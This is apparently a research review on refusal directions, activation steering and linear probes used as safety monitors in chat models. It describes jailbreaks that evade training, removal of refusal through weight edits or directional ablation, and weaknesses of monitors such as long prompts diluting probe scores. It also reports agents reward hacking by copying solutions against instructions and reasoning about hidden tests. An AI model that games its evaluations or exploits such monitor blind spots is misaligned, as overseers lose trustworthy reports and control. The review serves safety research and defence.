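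Jailbreaks disguised as code remained the hardest to stop. Their success rate fell only from 35% to 29% in Llama and from 42% to 34% in Qwen. Chua and colleagues attribute this to the lack of a harmfulness signal for the training to amplify. They also found that someone with access to the weights could undo HARC through further training. They did not test attacks designed to defeat HARC.

### When "refusal" means harmful minus harmless

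Arditi and colleagues compared harmful with harmless prompts to find their refusal direction. Wang and colleagues used the same kind of comparison to find their safety subspaces, HARC used it to find both of its prompt directions, and Shah and colleagues used it to train their harmfulness probes. The same comparison can therefore produce a vector that one paper calls "harmfulness" and another calls "refusal".

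Suppose harmfulness adds (1, 0) to an activation and refusal adds (0, 1). Refused harmful requests then lie at (1, 1) and answered harmless ones at (0, 0). The difference between them contains equal parts of both concepts and has a cosine of 0.71 with the refusal direction. Adding this difference could cause refusals, and removing it could prevent them, but neither result would show which concept was responsible.

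In the simple example, comparing refused with answered requests within either the harmless or the harmful group would isolate (0, 1). Joad and colleagues made both comparisons in Gemma. The direction from harmless requests had an average cosine of only 0.10 with the usual difference between refused harmful and answered harmless requests. Its cosine with the direction from harmful requests was 0.28, although the two would be identical in the simple example.

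So the usual difference captured little of what distinguished refused from answered harmless requests. The within-group comparisons are imperfect too, because refused requests may differ from answered ones in topic or severity. The low cosine similarity is also hard to reconcile with Zhao and colleagues' finding that, at the end of the full prompt, refused harmless requests lie near refused harmful ones. The studies used different models, and nobody has tested both methods on the same model.

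*Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) instead defines its refusal direction as the difference between refused and non-refused BeaverTails prompts. This definition is closer to the behaviour, but the direction will still contain harmfulness if the model refuses more harmful prompts more often. Because definitions differ, two papers can report results for "the refusal direction" while studying different vectors.

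Adding or removing Arditi and colleagues' direction changed how often models refused, whatever it represents. But this doesn't show that a model represents refusal along that direction, or that the component along it measures how harmful a request is. When a jailbreak leads a model to accept a harmful request, the activations at the end of the full prompt can be much like those for a harmless one.

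## Why steering along a straight line succeeds or fails

Adding a fixed vector v to a chat model's activations h, so that h′ = h + αv, can make the model refuse harmless requests. Anyone who uses such vectors as a general tool assumes that the same vector works for every prompt, that a larger α gives more of the same effect, and that adding two vectors produces both of their effects.

All three would hold if the layers after the edit were linear. Let F(h) be the score that those layers give to some output. If F were linear, then

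F(h + αv) = F(h) + αF(v)

The change, αF(v), would be the same for every prompt, would double when α doubled, and would add up when two vectors were combined. Real layers are non-linear, but for a small push

F(h + αv) ≈ F(h) + α g(h)·v

where g(h) is the gradient of the score at h. In any smooth network, then, the effects of small pushes are roughly proportional to the dose and roughly additive, however the network stores its concepts. Successful steering at small doses is therefore weak evidence for linear storage. The gradient also depends on h, so the same push can have different effects on different prompts, and the approximation breaks down when the push is large.

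### One vector for four tasks

In two experiments on common language models, Hewitt found vectors that violate the assumptions about dose and addition. Hewitt trained these vectors by gradient descent to make responses suited to a task more probable, with a penalty for changing the model's output probabilities. One task was to write text that another language model would judge negative in sentiment, for example when asked for a few sentences about a weekly visit to the corner shop.

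In one experiment, a single direction steered for four different tasks at four different lengths, with each length working for only one task. This conflicts with Olah's tenet of intensity as scaling, under which a longer vector should give a stronger version of the same behaviour. In the other experiment, two vectors each steered for a different task, but their sum steered for an unrelated third task. Under composition as addition, the sum should have produced both original behaviours.

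Hewitt rejects the objection that optimised vectors are unnatural. The objection is that an optimiser free to set thousands of numbers may find a vector unlike anything that text produces, whereas a difference in means at least comes from real activations. Hewitt replies that optimised vectors steer better than differences in means while preserving the quality of the text, and that an average of activations in a high-dimensional space is an odd object too. Hewitt asks anyone who thinks the distinction matters to define naturalness formally, and grants that a definition that avoids these counterexamples may exist.

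Hewitt is right that averaging real activations doesn't guarantee a natural intervention. Adding a large enough multiple of a difference in means also moves an activation far from any that text produces. A more useful definition would call an intervention natural if the edited activation lies in a region where ordinary text often produces activations. The objection could then be tested by measuring whether the edited activations stay in that region at all four lengths.

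### Storage and processing

A network can store concepts linearly in its activations and still process them non-linearly. Olah's tenets describe the storage, while Hewitt's experiments measure how later layers process an edited activation.

Suppose x is an activation's component along a unit vector v, and on ordinary text x lies between 0 and 1 and is proportional to how formal the text is. One later neuron outputs x and promotes formal wording. Another outputs 3 × max(0, x − 5) and promotes French. Ordinary text never activates the French neuron through v, because x stays below 5. The neuron with the larger output determines the model's behaviour. If we add 3v to an informal text with x = 0, the neurons output 3 and 0, so the model writes formally. If we add 10v instead, they output 10 and 15, so it writes in French. Adding v can therefore change either formality or language, depending on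 how much is added, even though the network stores formality exactly as Olah describes.

Addition can fail in a similar way. Suppose x and y are the strengths of two concepts with perpendicular directions, and each concept promotes its own behaviour with that strength. A neuron that outputs 4 × max(0, x + y − 1.5) promotes a third behaviour. When only one concept is present, at strength 1, this neuron outputs 0. When both are present at strength 1, it outputs 2, and the third behaviour outweighs each of the other two. The combined behaviour is therefore not the sum of the separate behaviours, even though the activation is exactly the sum of the concept vectors. This could easily happen on ordinary text, because a network often has to treat a combination of concepts differently from each concept alone.

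Hewitt's results are therefore evidence mainly about how the network processes activations, which Hewitt calls "highly non-linear processing of activation directions". Evidence about how it stores concepts would have to come from unedited activations. If texts suited to the four tasks naturally produced activations at four distances along the same line, length would encode which concept was present. Csordás and colleagues found something close to this in their small recurrent networks, where a vector's length encodes a token's position.

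The distinction matters less to someone who only wants to control a model, because the assumptions about dose and addition are about behaviour. Hewitt's vectors show that these assumptions don't hold for every vector that steers well, but they don't show how often the assumptions fail for commonly used vectors. Hewitt also accepts that some directions may be truly linear. The practical advice is to expect that a network may respond to any intervention in a complex way, and to rely on strong evaluations.

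As with refusal cones, many different vectors can produce the same behaviour. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) tested five traits in two models and found that perpendicular perturbations and alternative extraction methods gave vectors with equivalent effects on behaviour. The small-push approximation helps to explain this, because g(h)·v stays the same when any vector perpendicular to the gradient is added to v. In 4,096 dimensions, 4,095 independent directions are perpendicular to the gradient. The vectors reliably changed behaviour as intended, but this didn't show which direction, if any, represented the trait.

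A comparison with sparse autoencoders supports the same conclusion. Shukla, in *Behavior Is Not Representation*, used four methods to build steering vectors for 950 concepts in Gemma-2-2B and decomposed the vectors into sparse autoencoder features. The feature for the intended concept was among the top 20 in at most 0.4% of cases, no better than chance. This is weaker evidence against linear storage than it seems, because a sparse autoencoder learns to rebuild whole activations from features with positive strengths. A steering vector is often a difference between activations, in which some features should have negative strengths, so the autoencoder may decompose it badly even if the model stores the concept along a direction.

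### Differences between prompts

Early studies cast doubt on the assumption that one steering vector works for every prompt. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) found that a vector's effect varied with the behaviour and the individual prompt. Some interventions had the opposite of the intended effect. *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs* (Braun, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2024) reported that many behaviours could not be steered at any layer or strength.

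The examples used to build a steering vector partly predict how well it will work. When the examples come in matched pairs, the difference in means is the average of the differences within each pair. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) found that steering worked better when these differences pointed in similar directions and when the positive and negative activations were well separated.

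The mean of the differences is a good summary of them only if they point in similar directions. Suppose each difference has length 1 and the average cosine between two of them is c. With many pairs, the cosine between a typical difference and the mean is about √c. If c is 0.81, this cosine is 0.9, so the mean is a good summary of what changes in each pair. If c is 0.04, this cosine is only 0.2, and 96% of the squared length of a typical difference lies in other directions. For most prompts, the resulting steering vector then describes little of the change that a real example would involve.

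Agreement and separation only partly predict how well steering works. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites later work in which such estimates did not consistently match steering results across settings and datasets.

One response is to let the intervention depend on the prompt. *MetaSteer* (2026) learns a non-linear intervention that changes with the context, on the grounds that a global vector can't suit every context if the representation of a concept varies with the input. A less drastic option is to keep the direction fixed and vary only the dose:

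h′ = h + (s·h)v

Here the vector s sets the steering strength based on the current activation. Directional ablation is the special case s = −v.

One fixed direction can be enough for steering, even when a model needs different strengths in different contexts. For example, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote a program that edited the weights of a small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, and improved its mathematics. *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”* (ZhiW, 2026) showed that the edit amounts to steering along a fixed direction with a strength that depends linearly on the activation. Astra built the direction from short synthetic texts with and without repetition, because the small model often got stuck in loops. Training the vector that sets the strength could improve the results further.

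### The cylindrical account

Gao and colleagues explain the variation between prompts while keeping the linear assumption that each concept has a fixed direction. They drop the assumption that independent concepts have perpendicular directions, because some directions have to overlap in superposition.

For a given prompt, let r be the original representation and r(c) the representation of a fluent response that expresses the target concept. The difference between them is a sum of contributions from several concepts:

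r(c) − r = α₁a₁ + α₂a₂ + …

where the vectors a are concept directions. This difference is the central axis for that prompt. Each contribution may have a part perpendicular to the axis, but these parts must cancel out, because the total lies along the axis.

Suppose the axis is (4, 0), made up of (3, 1) from the target concept and (1, −1) from all the others. The steering vectors (4, 1) and (4, −1) are each about 14 degrees from the axis, so a measure of alignment would give them the same score. But (4, 1) is closer in direction to the target concept's contribution, and (4, −1) is closer to that of the other concepts. According to the hypothesis, the target concept should appear more readily with (4, 1).

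In a real model, the perpendicular parts occupy many dimensions. Gao and colleagues summarise them with a plane, which together with the axis gives the "cylinder" of the name. Pushes into some sectors of the plane help the target concept appear, while pushes into others delay or suppress it. Gao and colleagues prove that one can estimate the strength of the push within the plane from the axis and the steering vector, but can't tell from the axis which sectors are favourable. In the example, an observer who knows only the total of (4, 0) can't tell whether the target contributed (3, 1) or (3, −1).

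*The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for LLM Steering* (Gao, 2026) reports favourable and unfavourable sectors in experiments with 100 concepts in Gemma-2B and Llama-2-7B. In one example, the prompt was a request for help with a crossword, and the target concept was the syntax of the programming languages C and C++. Some pushes soon produced an explanation of data types, while others still produced crossword tips. Pushing harder in the perpendicular plane made the target concept appear earlier but also made the text break down earlier. Pushing only along the axis gave the most stable output.

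These sectors are weaker evidence for overlapping concepts than they appear. In any smooth network, a small push in the plane raises the desired score if it points the same way as the score's gradient and lowers it if it points the opposite way. Favourable and unfavourable sectors would therefore appear even if the variation came from non-linear layers rather than from overlapping concept directions. In thousands of dimensions, the overlap between most pairs of concepts could also be very small.

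The proof of unpredictability is also narrow in scope. It shows that the difference vector alone doesn't determine the favourable sectors, but someone with access to the model could look for them by computing a gradient or trying a few small pushes. Finding the axis is the larger practical difficulty, because it requires the representation of a good response to the same prompt one wants to steer.

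### Larger doses and their costs

Even ordinary steering vectors eventually stop producing more of the same effect as their strength increases. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) used steering to control properties of model-written summaries, such as topic, sentiment and readability. Steering worked, but high strengths led to repetition and made-up facts.

One likely reason steering can fail is that a large push overwhelms the rest of the activation. If an activation has length 10 and a perpendicular push has length 30, the result has length 31.6. In models that rescale activations before each layer, the original activation would shrink to about a third of its former size. Spherical steering avoids the change in length by rotating the activation towards the concept vector. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering Through Angle* says that studies of the method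 had not properly tested whether the length needs to stay exactly constant.

Steering tends to degrade a model's general performance, often substantially, and many papers don't measure this or underestimate it, as *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs* noted in 2024. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, measures the degradation systematically in four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, across seven behaviours including refusal, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and hallucination. Each steering vector is the average difference between activations at two opposite answers to the same question.

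For each model, behaviour and direction of steering, Raj chose the layer where steering worked best. Raj then chose the dose that changed the behaviour most without lowering accuracy on any of three tests of knowledge and common sense by more than a set limit of 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. To be cautious, Raj applied the limit to the lower end of the confidence interval. Raj then tested these settings, unchanged, on new questions.

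| Capability budget | Combinations with any steering, out of 56 | Passed on both behaviour and capability | Share of steered combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 | 37.5% |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 | 72.7% |
| 5 points | 56 | 43 | 76.8% |

At the strictest budget, the best permitted choice in 32 of the 56 combinations was not to steer. Steering changed the behaviour on new questions in 23 of the other 24, so nearly all the failures came from lost capability. The cautious rule probably exaggerates these failures, as Raj acknowledges. For example, if steering changes 6% of the answers on a 1,500-question test, half for the better and half for the worse, the true loss is zero. But the lower end of the confidence interval is at least a point below zero, so the setting fails the 1-point budget.

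The vectors did raise the probability of the intended answer on new questions, by 12 percentage points on average. Random vectors of the same length and vectors built from the same examples with shuffled labels had almost no effect. Random vectors scaled to disturb unrelated outputs as much as the original vectors did also failed to raise the probability, so the increase was not just a side effect of damaging the model.

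Steering that passed the three protected tests could still harm other abilities. At the 3-point budget, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, fell by an average of 10 points. This estimate is rough, because each setting was tested on only 64 problems, and only 14 of the 56 settings showed a clear decline. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by an average of 6.6%, with larger increases at larger doses.

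Raj also tested whether steering one behaviour changes the others, which matters for combining vectors. The cosine between two vectors weakly predicted whether steering with one would raise or lower the other's behaviour (rank correlation 0.29). It barely predicted the size of the effect, so checking the angle between two vectors can't replace testing them together.

The results also changed when the models wrote free answers instead of choosing between two given answers. Another language model rated how strongly the answers displayed each behaviour on a scale from 0 to 4, and the table shows the average ratings.

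| Behaviour | Steered against it | No steering | Steered towards it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | about 2.08 | 1.86 | about 2.08 |

Steering changed sycophancy as intended in both directions. Steering against refusal reduced it, but steering towards refusal did not increase it. Steering either way made hallucination slightly more common. Adding Arditi and colleagues' refusal direction did cause refusals, but they derived it from different prompts and chose it without a capability limit as strict as Raj's. The test of free answers also used only 24 prompts per behaviour.

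Some steering effects carried over to unfamiliar questions. Sycophancy vectors built from questions about either politics or language research kept their intended effect on the other subject in 14 of 16 cases. Among the nine cases with a clear effect on the original subject, the typical effect on the new one was a little under half as large. This partly supports the assumption that one vector works everywhere, but a steering strength chosen on one kind of prompt may be too weak on another.

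### Leaving the curve

If a concept's activations lie on a curve, a straight path between two of them can pass through points where no real activations lie. For example, if the activations lie on a circle of radius 1 centred at (0, 0), the midpoint between (1, 0) and (−1, 0) is (0, 0), which corresponds to no value of the concept. Later layers were not trained on such activations, so there is no reason to expect them to produce a sensible intermediate output.

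A geodesic is the shortest path between two points that stays on a curve or surface. The ratio of its length to the straight-line distance between the points measures how much the path bends. For opposite points on a circle of radius 1, the geodesic is half the circumference, π, and the straight line is the diameter, 2, so the ratio is π/2, or about 1.57. On a flat surface without gaps, the ratio is always 1.

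Steering along a straight line can work well for small changes even when a concept's representation is curved, because a short line stays close to the curve. If the days of the week were evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1, the path along the circle from Monday to Tuesday would be 1.03 times as long as the straight line between them. From Monday to Thursday it would be 1.38 times as long. The midpoint of the straight line would be 0.90 from the centre for Monday to Tuesday, but only 0.22 for Monday to Thursday.

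### Manifold steering

Wurgaft and colleagues compared steering along straight and curved paths in Llama 3.1 8B. They used questions about weekdays, months, letters and ages, such as what day comes four days after Monday. For each possible answer, they averaged the activations at layer 28, then fitted a smooth curve through the averages. They then replaced the model's activation with points along a path from one answer's average to another's, following either the fitted curve (manifold steering) or a straight line (the linear baseline).

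They also fitted a curve to the output probabilities the model produces without intervention, and measured how far the outputs deviated from that curve along each path. Smaller deviations mean more natural outputs.

| Task | Curved path | Straight path |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

The curved paths were about 2.8 times better on average. Along them, the most likely answer moved through neighbouring values in order, for example from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday. On the straight paths, probability jumped between values that are not next to each other. Partway along a straight path between two weekdays, the model could favour words that are not weekdays, as the AI research company Goodfire shows in *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*.

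Wurgaft and colleagues also tested the connection in reverse, by choosing a series of outputs along the natural output curve and searching for activations that would produce them. The activation curve matched the resulting paths better than a straight line did. For letters, the curve explained 78% of the variation in the path, compared with 23% for the straight line. This makes it less likely that the curve's advantage comes only from how they fitted it.

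The method also worked for two-dimensional shapes. When a prompt arranged arbitrary words on a 5 × 5 grid, steering along the fitted surface could change a word's row without changing its column. In a small model that predicts video frames of a car in a valley, steering along the curved path moved the car smoothly up the hill, while steering along the straight path produced blurred cars at intermediate positions.

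The curved path improves only the intermediate outputs, because both paths begin and end at the same averages. Someone who wants a model to refuse a request cares mostly about the end of the path, where the straight path is just as good. The curve would matter more for partial changes, such as making a model somewhat more cautious. Some concepts may have no natural intermediate outputs. The curve between Monday and Tuesday is an interpolation, and Gupta and colleagues' results suggest that the model may represent separate days rather than a continuous ring. Wurgaft and colleagues did not test safety behaviours, so their results don't show whether a curved path would work better for steering refusal or harmfulness.

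### Curveball steering

Raval, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Curveball Steering*, did test traits related to safety, including power-seeking and corrigibility, which is the willingness to accept correction. Their method converts each activation into coordinates that include products of its entries, using a technique called polynomial kernel PCA. A curve in the original space can be straight in these coordinates. If φ is the conversion and z the normalised difference between the two class averages in the new coordinates, the edited activation is

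h′ = φ⁻¹(φ(h) + αz) + r

The inverse φ⁻¹ is approximate, and r is the part of the original activation that the new coordinates don't capture. Putting r back preserves information unrelated to the behaviour. The main baseline is ordinary steering with a normalised difference in means.

Raval and colleagues first tested the method on artificial data, with two classes on patches of a sphere whose curvature they could adjust. When the curvature was low, bending the path helped little. In the most curved cases, Curveball strayed about a third as far from the surface as linear steering did.

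They then compared the methods in two small chat models, Llama-3.2-1B and Phi-3.5-mini. Curveball was better than linear steering at changing which of two answers the models preferred on several safety traits, such as power-seeking. It also did better on many emotional traits in free text, such as enthusiasm. Raj's results are a reason for caution about the safety traits, because a vector that shifts a choice between two answers may not have the same effect when the model writes freely.

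It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from curvature. Raval and colleagues measured the distance ratio on activations for self-awareness, wealth-seeking, corrigibility and power-seeking. Many values were well above 1, which they interpreted as evidence against a linear geometry. They trained networks to compress activations into a few coordinates and rebuild them, then measured the geodesic by its length in the rebuilt activations but the straight line by its length in the compressed coordinates. A network that only doubles the size of a flat surface would therefore give a ratio of 2 without any bending. The estimated geodesics also become longer where the networks disagree, such as in a gap between two clusters. High ratios could therefore come from stretching or from gaps in the data, and even if the cloud of activations is curved, the concept being steered may not be.

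Researchers have also begun to develop non-linear interventions on refusal itself, as in Kim (2026), *Non-linear Interventions on Large Language Models*.

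## How linear probes perform as safety monitors

A linear probe that monitors a chatbot's traffic reads the model's activations to separate harmful conversations from harmless ones. Unlike a steering vector, which works only if the model's later layers respond to it as intended, the probe doesn't have to use a direction that the model itself uses. Its linear boundary can be useful even if a curved one would fit slightly better, but it has to separate the two kinds of conversation in real traffic, nearly all of which is harmless.

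### Why a high AUROC is not enough

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained probes to recognise conversations in which a model's output could have serious consequences, such as requests for medical or investment advice. The probes read one layer of Llama-3.3-70B and learned from examples written by GPT-4o. On six other datasets, five of them human-written, the best probes had an average AUROC above 0.91. Medium-sized language models that classified the text directly did about as well but needed roughly a million times more computation, because the probes reuse activations the monitored model has already computed.

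With the threshold set to flag 1% of low-stakes conversations, the best probe caught only 43% of the high-stakes ones, and the best language model caught 55%. Half of the test conversations were high-stakes, a much larger share than is typical. If 100 of 100,000 conversations were high-stakes, the probe would catch 43 of them and flag about 999 others, so only about 4% of the flagged conversations would be high-stakes.

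McKenzie and colleagues suggest a cascade, in which the probe screens every conversation and a larger model checks the uncertain cases. They sent the conversations with probe scores closest to the median to the larger model and averaged the two scores. With one fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model, checking 40% of conversations worked as well as checking all of them. However, scores near the median are the uncertain ones only when the classes are about equally common. In real traffic, most conversations are harmless, including those with median scores, so a deployed cascade has to check the high scores instead.

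The probe also reacted to individual words. It classified a message about collecting a food delivery through emergency exit doors as high-stakes, but not the same message without the word "emergency". Training on just 32 labelled conversations from the intended setting improved the probe, and with more it outperformed a prompted Llama-3.3-70B.

### From token scores to one decision

A linear probe scores the activation at each token t as sₜ = w·hₜ + b. To judge a whole conversation, a monitor has to pool these scores, and many pooling methods are non-linear.

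| Pooling method | Score for the whole text | Linear in the activations? |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | Average of all sₜ | Yes |
| Last token | The final sₜ | Yes |
| Maximum | Highest sₜ | No |
| Softmax | Average of sₜ, with more weight on high scores | No |
| Attention | Average of v·hₜ, weighted by exp(q·hₜ) | No |
| Rolling means | Highest average over any run of neighbouring tokens | No |

An attention probe learns two vectors, q, which determines how much each token counts, and v, which determines what it contributes. The probe's output isn't linear in the activations because a token's weight and its contribution both depend on them. McKenzie and colleagues found that attention, softmax and mean pooling worked best, with only small differences between them, while probes that used only the last token did consistently badly.

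### Anthropic's probe and cascade

The system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* is meant to stop Claude from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe scores every token while Claude writes its answer. The score is a weighted sum of the activations from all layers.

Reading all layers makes the probe more powerful than a linear probe on one layer. In Anthropic's tests, the probe that read every layer let through about 1.4% of attacks, and probes that read fewer layers let through more. As the exclusive-or example showed, a concept may become linearly readable only at a later layer, so the success of an all-layer probe doesn't show that harmfulness has a direction at any particular layer.

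Single tokens can have misleadingly high scores, so training uses the average score over the last 16 tokens. In deployment, the system uses a moving average that requires storing only one number:

new average = α × (current token's score) + (1 − α) × (old average)

Both averages are linear in the activations.

The training labels apply to whole exchanges, which causes a difficulty. Two exchanges can begin with the same harmless text, after which only one becomes harmful. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% probability of harm throughout the shared beginning. Anthropic instead weights the error at each position by

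exp(zₜ) ÷ (sum of exp(z) over all positions)

where zₜ is the smoothed score. Suppose a harmful exchange has 100 positions that score −3 and 10 that score +3. The low-scoring positions make up 91% of the exchange but get only about 2% of the weight, so the probe can treat them as harmless at little cost. In a harmless exchange, a confident false alarm gets most of the weight. The weighting is non-linear, but it only affects which weights the probe learns. The finished probe still computes a weighted sum.

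The system's decision step is non-linear. It escalates an exchange as soon as the smoothed score passes a threshold at any token, which amounts to comparing the maximum score with the threshold. A classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 then scores the exchange, and the final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's.

On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attempts to break the safeguards, the probe alone beat a small external classifier and nearly matched the one based on Haiku, but it flagged harmless scientific requests more often. Combining the probe with the Haiku classifier worked better than combining two external classifiers, because the probe's errors overlapped less with those of the external classifiers.

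Anthropic then ran the full system on a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic. The system marked 0.05% of the traffic for refusal, so the second stage cleared more than 99% of what the probe escalated. The table compares the system with earlier ones. In the table, a serious attack is one that got detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions.

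| System | Relative computing cost | Serious attacks found | Attempts | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One large classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then large | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The saving in compute is large and clear, but the evidence for greater robustness is weaker than the success rates make it look. The new system had one serious successful attack in 198,000 attempts. At the two-classifier system's rate, the expected number would be 1.7, so finding one is no sign of improvement. Even at the previous generation's rate, there would be about a one in nine chance of finding one or none. The new system also refused slightly more traffic than the two systems before it. The results support using a linear probe as a filter and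 as part of the final score, but they don't show that a probe could work alone.

Probes that detect harmful intent can still be misled by harmless technical language. In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, a study with several Anthropic authors, He, Sel and colleagues (2026) found that these probes often rely on a few high-scoring words, which also occur in legitimate biology discussions. They trained a probe on the average of its eight highest-scoring 16-token windows and penalised uneven scores in harmless exchanges. This raised the share of harmful exchanges caught at a 1% false-alarm rate by about 36% relative to strong earlier probes, although the baseline AUROC was already 0.974.

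The windows can overlap, so one high-scoring word raises 16 of them at once, and the top eight may all contain it. Using eight windows therefore protects less against isolated spikes than it seems to. The penalty on uneven scores addresses these spikes more directly. He and colleagues also got better results from the outputs of the attention and feed-forward steps than from the residual stream, which most probe studies use.

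### Google DeepMind's probes and long prompts

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) tested probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes read one middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash and check only the user's input. These requests are hard to detect because they resemble requests from defenders and students.

Most of the probes were trained only on short prompts. The test included prompts of up to about a million tokens, in which a harmful request came before, after or between large amounts of code. The weighted error in the table covers nine test sets and counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack.

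| Classifier | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Harmless security conversations flagged | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 99.1% | 0.5% | 8.2% | 6.18% |
| Linear, highest moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 75.4% | 8.63% |
| Attention | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.3% | 3.53% |
| Attention in rolling windows | 3.0% | 1.2% | 11.5% | 2.64% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 4.9% | 2.38% |
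| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text | 6.1% | 0.7% | 19.7% | 2.04% |

The percentages for security conversations are all multiples of one in 61, so small differences in that column mean little.

Both linear probes have the same weights and differ only in pooling and threshold. The probe that averages token scores missed nearly every long attack, while the other missed almost none. The misses therefore came from averaging, which diluted the signal, and not from the direction the probes share. Suppose the 100 tokens of a harmful request each score +10 and all other tokens score −1. In a prompt of 1,000 tokens, the mean is +0.1, just above zero. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, it is −0.999, almost the same as for a prompt with no harmful request.

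Taking the maximum avoids dilution but makes false alarms more likely on long prompts. If each harmless token has a one-in-a-million chance of passing the threshold, independently of the others, a 1,000-token prompt triggers an alarm 0.1% of the time and a 900,000-token prompt 59% of the time. The linear probe with a moving average and several of the more complex designs had this problem.

Kramár and colleagues selected the attention probe with rolling windows for further tests. It computes attention-weighted averages over ten tokens at a time and uses the highest average. They also introduced MultiMax, which learns several scoring vectors, takes the highest-scoring token for each, and adds up the results. AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs, tried about 2,500 designs and arrived at similar ones.

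All of these attention and MultiMax probes first pass each activation through a small neural network, so even their token scores are non-linear. The attention probes in the table beat both linear probes on weighted error, but they differ from the linear probes in both the network and the pooling, so the comparison doesn't show whether a non-linear boundary was necessary. A linear token score with the same rolling attention would have been a useful control. Training an attention probe on long prompts also solved the problem, but took 22 times as much compute to train.

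In Google's cascade, Gemini reads only the prompts whose probe scores fall between two thresholds, and the probe decides the rest. Sending about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than using either the probe or Gemini alone. However, the margins of error are wide, and Kramár and colleagues used the test results to find the best operating points.

Their findings informed the probes Google has deployed in user-facing versions of Gemini, although the deployed probes may differ from those in the table. Nobody has compared Google's and Anthropic's designs on the same traffic, so it's unclear whether the neural network in Google's probes helps more than the additional layers in Anthropic's.

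### Probes for reward hacking

Probes can monitor a model's behaviour as well as users' requests. Reward hacking means getting a high score on a task without doing it as intended, for example by exploiting a bug in the grading program. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports this behaviour in 50% to 96% of runs across three capable open models (Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max) and three benchmarks for AI agents. Its examples include copying remembered solutions against instructions, but also recognising an evaluation and reasoning about hidden tests.

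The probe's direction is a difference in means computed from simple synthetic code examples, so the score at each token is linear. To find out what the direction represents, Goodfire looked for internet text with high scores. One passage described computers designed to do well on speed tests rather than in normal use. Another described an image-processing system that cheated by hiding information it would need later. These texts are very different from the training examples, which suggests that the direction doesn't just mark a coding style. According to Goodfire, the probes also caught cases that language models missed when they read the agents' written reasoning.

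The claim that models "know" they are cheating needs more evidence than this. An agent that honestly discusses hidden tests, or warns against gaming them, might also score highly on the probe. Such runs would be the matched harmless examples for this kind of probe. False alarms deserve particular attention because hacking was so common that a monitor that flagged every run would be right 50% to 96% of the time.

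*Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* used linear classifiers on sparse autoencoder features and found that the signal of reward hacking often appeared early in a model's reasoning, which could give probes an advantage over checks of the finished output. But *linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking* found no such advantage in a small case, where a model with half a billion parameters learned to exploit a planted bug in an arithmetic task. Linear probes detected this almost perfectly, but simple output checks, such as string matching, worked just as well because the model had learned only obvious tricks.

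### When the model changes

Companies replace their models often, and training a new probe each time takes labelled data and computation. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* tested whether an old probe still works on a model's successors. It trained a probe on each of four base models, which had 7 to 32 billion parameters, using the 450 prompts of XSTest, in which safe and unsafe requests share alarming words. It then applied each probe unchanged to two successors of the base model: the developer's chat model and a distilled model trained on reasoning written by the stronger model DeepSeek-R1.

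The difference-in-means vector between unsafe and safe prompts rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but the change in the probe's AUROC ranged from −0.011 to +0.027 on held-out XSTest prompts and from −0.015 to +0.053 on other datasets.

A simple model shows why such a large rotation can do so little damage. Suppose the scores for safe and unsafe prompts form two bell curves whose means are d standard deviations apart. Then

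AUROC = Φ(d ÷ √2)

where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below x. If the activations form round clouds, rotating the direction by an angle θ multiplies d by cos θ. At 35 degrees, that leaves 82% of the separation, and an AUROC of 0.93 falls only to 0.89. The distilled models did better than this prediction and kept 88% to 98% of the separation. One likely reason is that part of the rotation was perpendicular to the probe's weights, where it can't affect the score.

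Although AUROC stayed stable, the probes raised more false alarms on the distilled models, which would matter to users. On the base models, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sound harmful. On the distilled models, the same probes flagged 38% to 68% at the same threshold. A threshold that caught 90% of unsafe XSTest prompts caught only 19% to 34% of toxic prompts from another dataset.

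Some of the probes' success came from the wording of the inputs. On XSTest, the probes still clearly beat a classifier that saw only the text, with AUROCs of 0.88 to 0.93 against 0.73. On the other datasets, they scored 0.67 to 0.84 against the classifier's 0.64, so for the lowest-scoring of the four models, the activations added almost nothing.

### When the conversation changes

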